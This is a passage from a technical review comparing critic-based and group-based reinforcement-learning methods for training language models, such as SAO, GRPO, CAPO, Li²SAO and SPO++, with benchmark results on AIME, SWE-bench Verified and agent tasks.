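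The remaining four points or so are not all due to the critic either, because SAO also used eight times as many problems per update and trained on fresher responses. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO with the new rule scored 27.0%, a difference of 14 tasks.

The ablations show that one response per prompt works only with a good baseline:

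| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Critic trained in full, without frozen layers | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| VAPO, without the new clipping rule | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Average of past rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

The model ended up slightly below its starting score on AIME 2025 when the baseline was the average of past rewards. VAPO has a critic but collapsed after about 90 steps, so a critic alone is not enough to keep asynchronous training stable. Hou and colleagues consider critic pretraining essential, but their ablations do not include a version without it.

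Another experiment simulated a user whose preferences change. The model wrote texts, and the reward favored one style, then a second, then a third. With a baseline equal to the mean of the last 128 rewards, the model adapted slowly after each change, because the mean still reflected the old preference. SAO recovered faster and reached higher rewards.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a report on the model, also describes the team's switch to PPO with a critic. According to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 51 on release in June 2026, the highest of any open-weight model at the time and 11 points above GLM-5.1, which is the same size. This result shows that critic-based training is practical at this scale, but the critic's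 contribution can't be determined from it because other parts of the model and its training changed too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also lists SAO among the techniques behind GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

Other agent projects from 2026 do not all use the same method. *T1* uses a critic as large as its policy. *ClawGym II*, which trains agents through existing agent software, studies both PPO and GRPO.

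### When the critic has no pretraining

Z.ai's pretrained critic is not public. Bai and colleagues therefore reproduced SAO without it, starting the critic as a copy of the policy and training it for only ten steps before the policy began to learn. They compared this version with GRPO on single-turn mathematics and on mathematics with Python. They also tested their own method, Li²SAO, which starts with groups and switches to a critic. The scores below are averages over three years of AIME:

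| Method | Single turn, step 100 | Single turn, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| SAO without pretraining | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% |

Without pretraining, the critic-based method started far behind on both tasks. It finished 1.7 points behind GRPO on single-turn problems and 1.4 points ahead with Python. These final gaps are small for a test of 90 problems, so they only weakly support the idea that a critic helps more with several rounds of tool use.

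The critic predicted rewards poorly at first. When the policy began to learn, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on single-turn problems and −5 on problems with Python, so its errors had about four and six times the variance of the rewards. Explained variance reached zero after about 30 steps on the single-turn problems and 36 on the problems with Python.

Bai and colleagues attribute the early deficit to this untrained critic. That explanation fits the Python task, where the policy fell behind at once. It fits the single-turn problems less well, because there the policy fell behind only after about 50 steps, when the critic was already better than a constant prediction. They also suggest that a critic has little to distinguish within one solution when the only reward comes at the end, and that a group already provides a good enough baseline.

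GRPO kept its ordinary clipping rule in this comparison, while the reproduction used SAO's, so the final difference between them combines the effects of the clipping rule and the critic. GRPO collapsed in Hou and colleagues' experiments but not here, perhaps because this model was smaller.

The same researchers also trained two 30-billion-parameter models to repair software, with 256 responses per update. On SWE-bench Verified, SAO without pretraining solved 25.4% of tasks with one model and 53.2% with the other. GRPO solved 24.6% and 52.8%, which is four fewer tasks and two fewer. GSPO, which also uses groups but clips whole responses, solved the most, with 25.8% and 53.6%. So even on long agent tasks, a critic without pretraining had no clear advantage over a well-chosen group method.

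### Credit for whole actions

An ordinary critic makes a prediction at every token, but an agent's situation changes only when it completes an action, such as a search or a purchase. Wang and colleagues' method, CAPO, uses the critic's prediction just before each action and gives all the action's tokens the same advantage. It also clips each action as a whole, correcting for the action's length.

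Their experiments show that a plain critic is not automatically better for agents. They trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on question answering, paper search, household tasks described in text, and WebShop, with 128 responses per update. GRPO beat ordinary PPO on 11 of 18 measures, whereas CAPO beat both on all 18. For the larger model, two of the measures were:

| Method | Household tasks | WebShop score |
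|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 81.4% | 65.8 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 70.2 |
| Credit per action, ordinary clipping | 84.3% | 73.8 |
| CAPO | 92.9% | 78.1 |

Assigning credit to whole actions accounts for a little under half of CAPO's lead over PPO on both measures. The new clipping accounts for the rest, as it did for much of SAO's lead.

Hou and colleagues got better results with critic predictions at every token than with one advantage per turn. After 400 steps, their usual per-token method scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, while two per-turn versions scored 85.8% and 87.3%. They argue that predictions at every token give the critic and the policy more detailed feedback.

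The discount factor $\gamma$ may explain part of the disagreement. CAPO uses $\gamma=0.99$, which leaves only 8% of a final reward after 250 tokens if applied at every token, but 95% after five actions if applied once per action. With this discount, credit per action led 78.1 to 71.9 on WebShop. Without discounting, as in most training of reasoning models, it led only 74.8 to 73.7. The tasks also differ. A turn in Hou and colleagues' experiments can contain a long stretch of mathematical reasoning, with good and bad steps that a single advantage cannot separate.

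### Between a group and a critic

A trainer can also estimate the success rate from a prompt's own history. Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) samples one response per prompt and keeps a running record of earlier successes and failures on it. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, describe the baseline as

$$\hat v_x=\frac{\alpha_x}{\alpha_x+\beta_x}$$

where $\alpha_x$ and $\beta_x$ are the weighted numbers of successes and failures on prompt $x$. Older results count for less because the policy has changed since. In SPO++, a result loses one eighth of its weight with each new version of the policy, so after 16 versions it has 12% left. This baseline adds no bias and needs neither a second network nor a group, but it gives every token in a response the same credit.

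A record of each prompt's past rewards is useful only if the same prompts come back often. Ruan and colleagues trained agents on 128 household tasks with 128 responses per step, so each task came up about once a step. With 17,000 problems and the same number of responses, each problem would return about once every 133 updates, and its last eight rewards would span more than 1,000 updates. These long gaps may explain why the average of past rewards did so badly in SAO's ablation. Keeping such a record also requires an initial estimate for each prompt, and it cannot help with requests that never recur.

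SPO++ learned faster than SPO, mainly because it computes the mean and standard deviation of the advantages over tokens instead of responses. On the household tasks, the average reward during training rose from 0.53 to 0.72 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and from 0.52 to 0.68 for one with 2 billion. Ruan and colleagues did not compare either method with GRPO or a critic.

Another option is a general value model that stays frozen during training, which avoids training a critic alongside the policy. Ruan and colleagues describe two such models. $V_0$ predicts the success rate from the prompt, and $V_{0.5}$ combines that prediction with the rewards of a few fresh responses. The success rate changes as the policy improves, and the fresh responses help correct the prediction. Because $V_0$ uses only the prompt, its predictions don't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a response.

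Sharing one network between the policy and the critic would save memory. *SAPO* (2026) represents the policy and its value estimates in a single model and uses neither groups nor a separate critic. It also notes that the two training goals could interfere with each other in an earlier shared design.

A critic can also use other responses to the same task. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) trains agents to operate iPhone apps. When another attempt at the task passed through a similar screen, the critic takes that attempt's reward there as an extra input. It can then learn how much weight to give that reward, whereas a plain average would treat the two screens as equivalent.

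EVPO, which Wei and colleagues mention as related work, uses explained variance to choose between the critic and a sampled baseline during training. Venkatraman and colleagues use a similar idea, but take a weighted average of the two.

Li²SAO makes a single switch during training. It begins with groups of eight responses, and the policy learns from GRPO's advantages while the critic trains in the background. In this phase, the critic predicts how much better a response will do than its group's average, so it cannot lower its loss just by recognizing easy prompts. The loss excludes the opening tokens that a correct and an incorrect response share. An additional loss trains the critic to rank correct responses above incorrect ones.

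Training switches to one response per prompt once the critic passes two tests for ten steps in a row. The critic must explain more than 20% of the variation in reward within groups, and it must rank the correct response higher in more than 65% of pairs of correct and incorrect responses. If the critic never meets this standard, training switches after 150 steps. In the mathematics experiments, the switch came at step 142 for single-turn problems and step 137 with Python.

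Li²SAO had the highest final score on both tasks, but part of its lead over GRPO cannot come from the critic. At step 100, Li²SAO had not yet switched from group advantages to the critic, but it was already 7.4 points ahead on single-turn problems. The new clipping rule or chance must explain that gap, which had narrowed to 3.4 points by step 500. The comparison with SAO without pretraining is fairer, because both used the same clipping rule. Starting with groups raised the final score by 5.1 points on single-turn problems and 1.4 points with Python.

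The switch also saved time. Li²SAO finished in 28.9 hours on single-turn problems and 33.1 hours with Python, about 7–9% faster than a run that used one response per prompt throughout. Responses were still short during the group phase, so waiting for the slowest one added little time. On SWE-bench Verified, Li²SAO repaired 27.2% of the faults with one model and 54.2% with the other, compared with 25.8% and 53.6% for GSPO, the best of the group methods.
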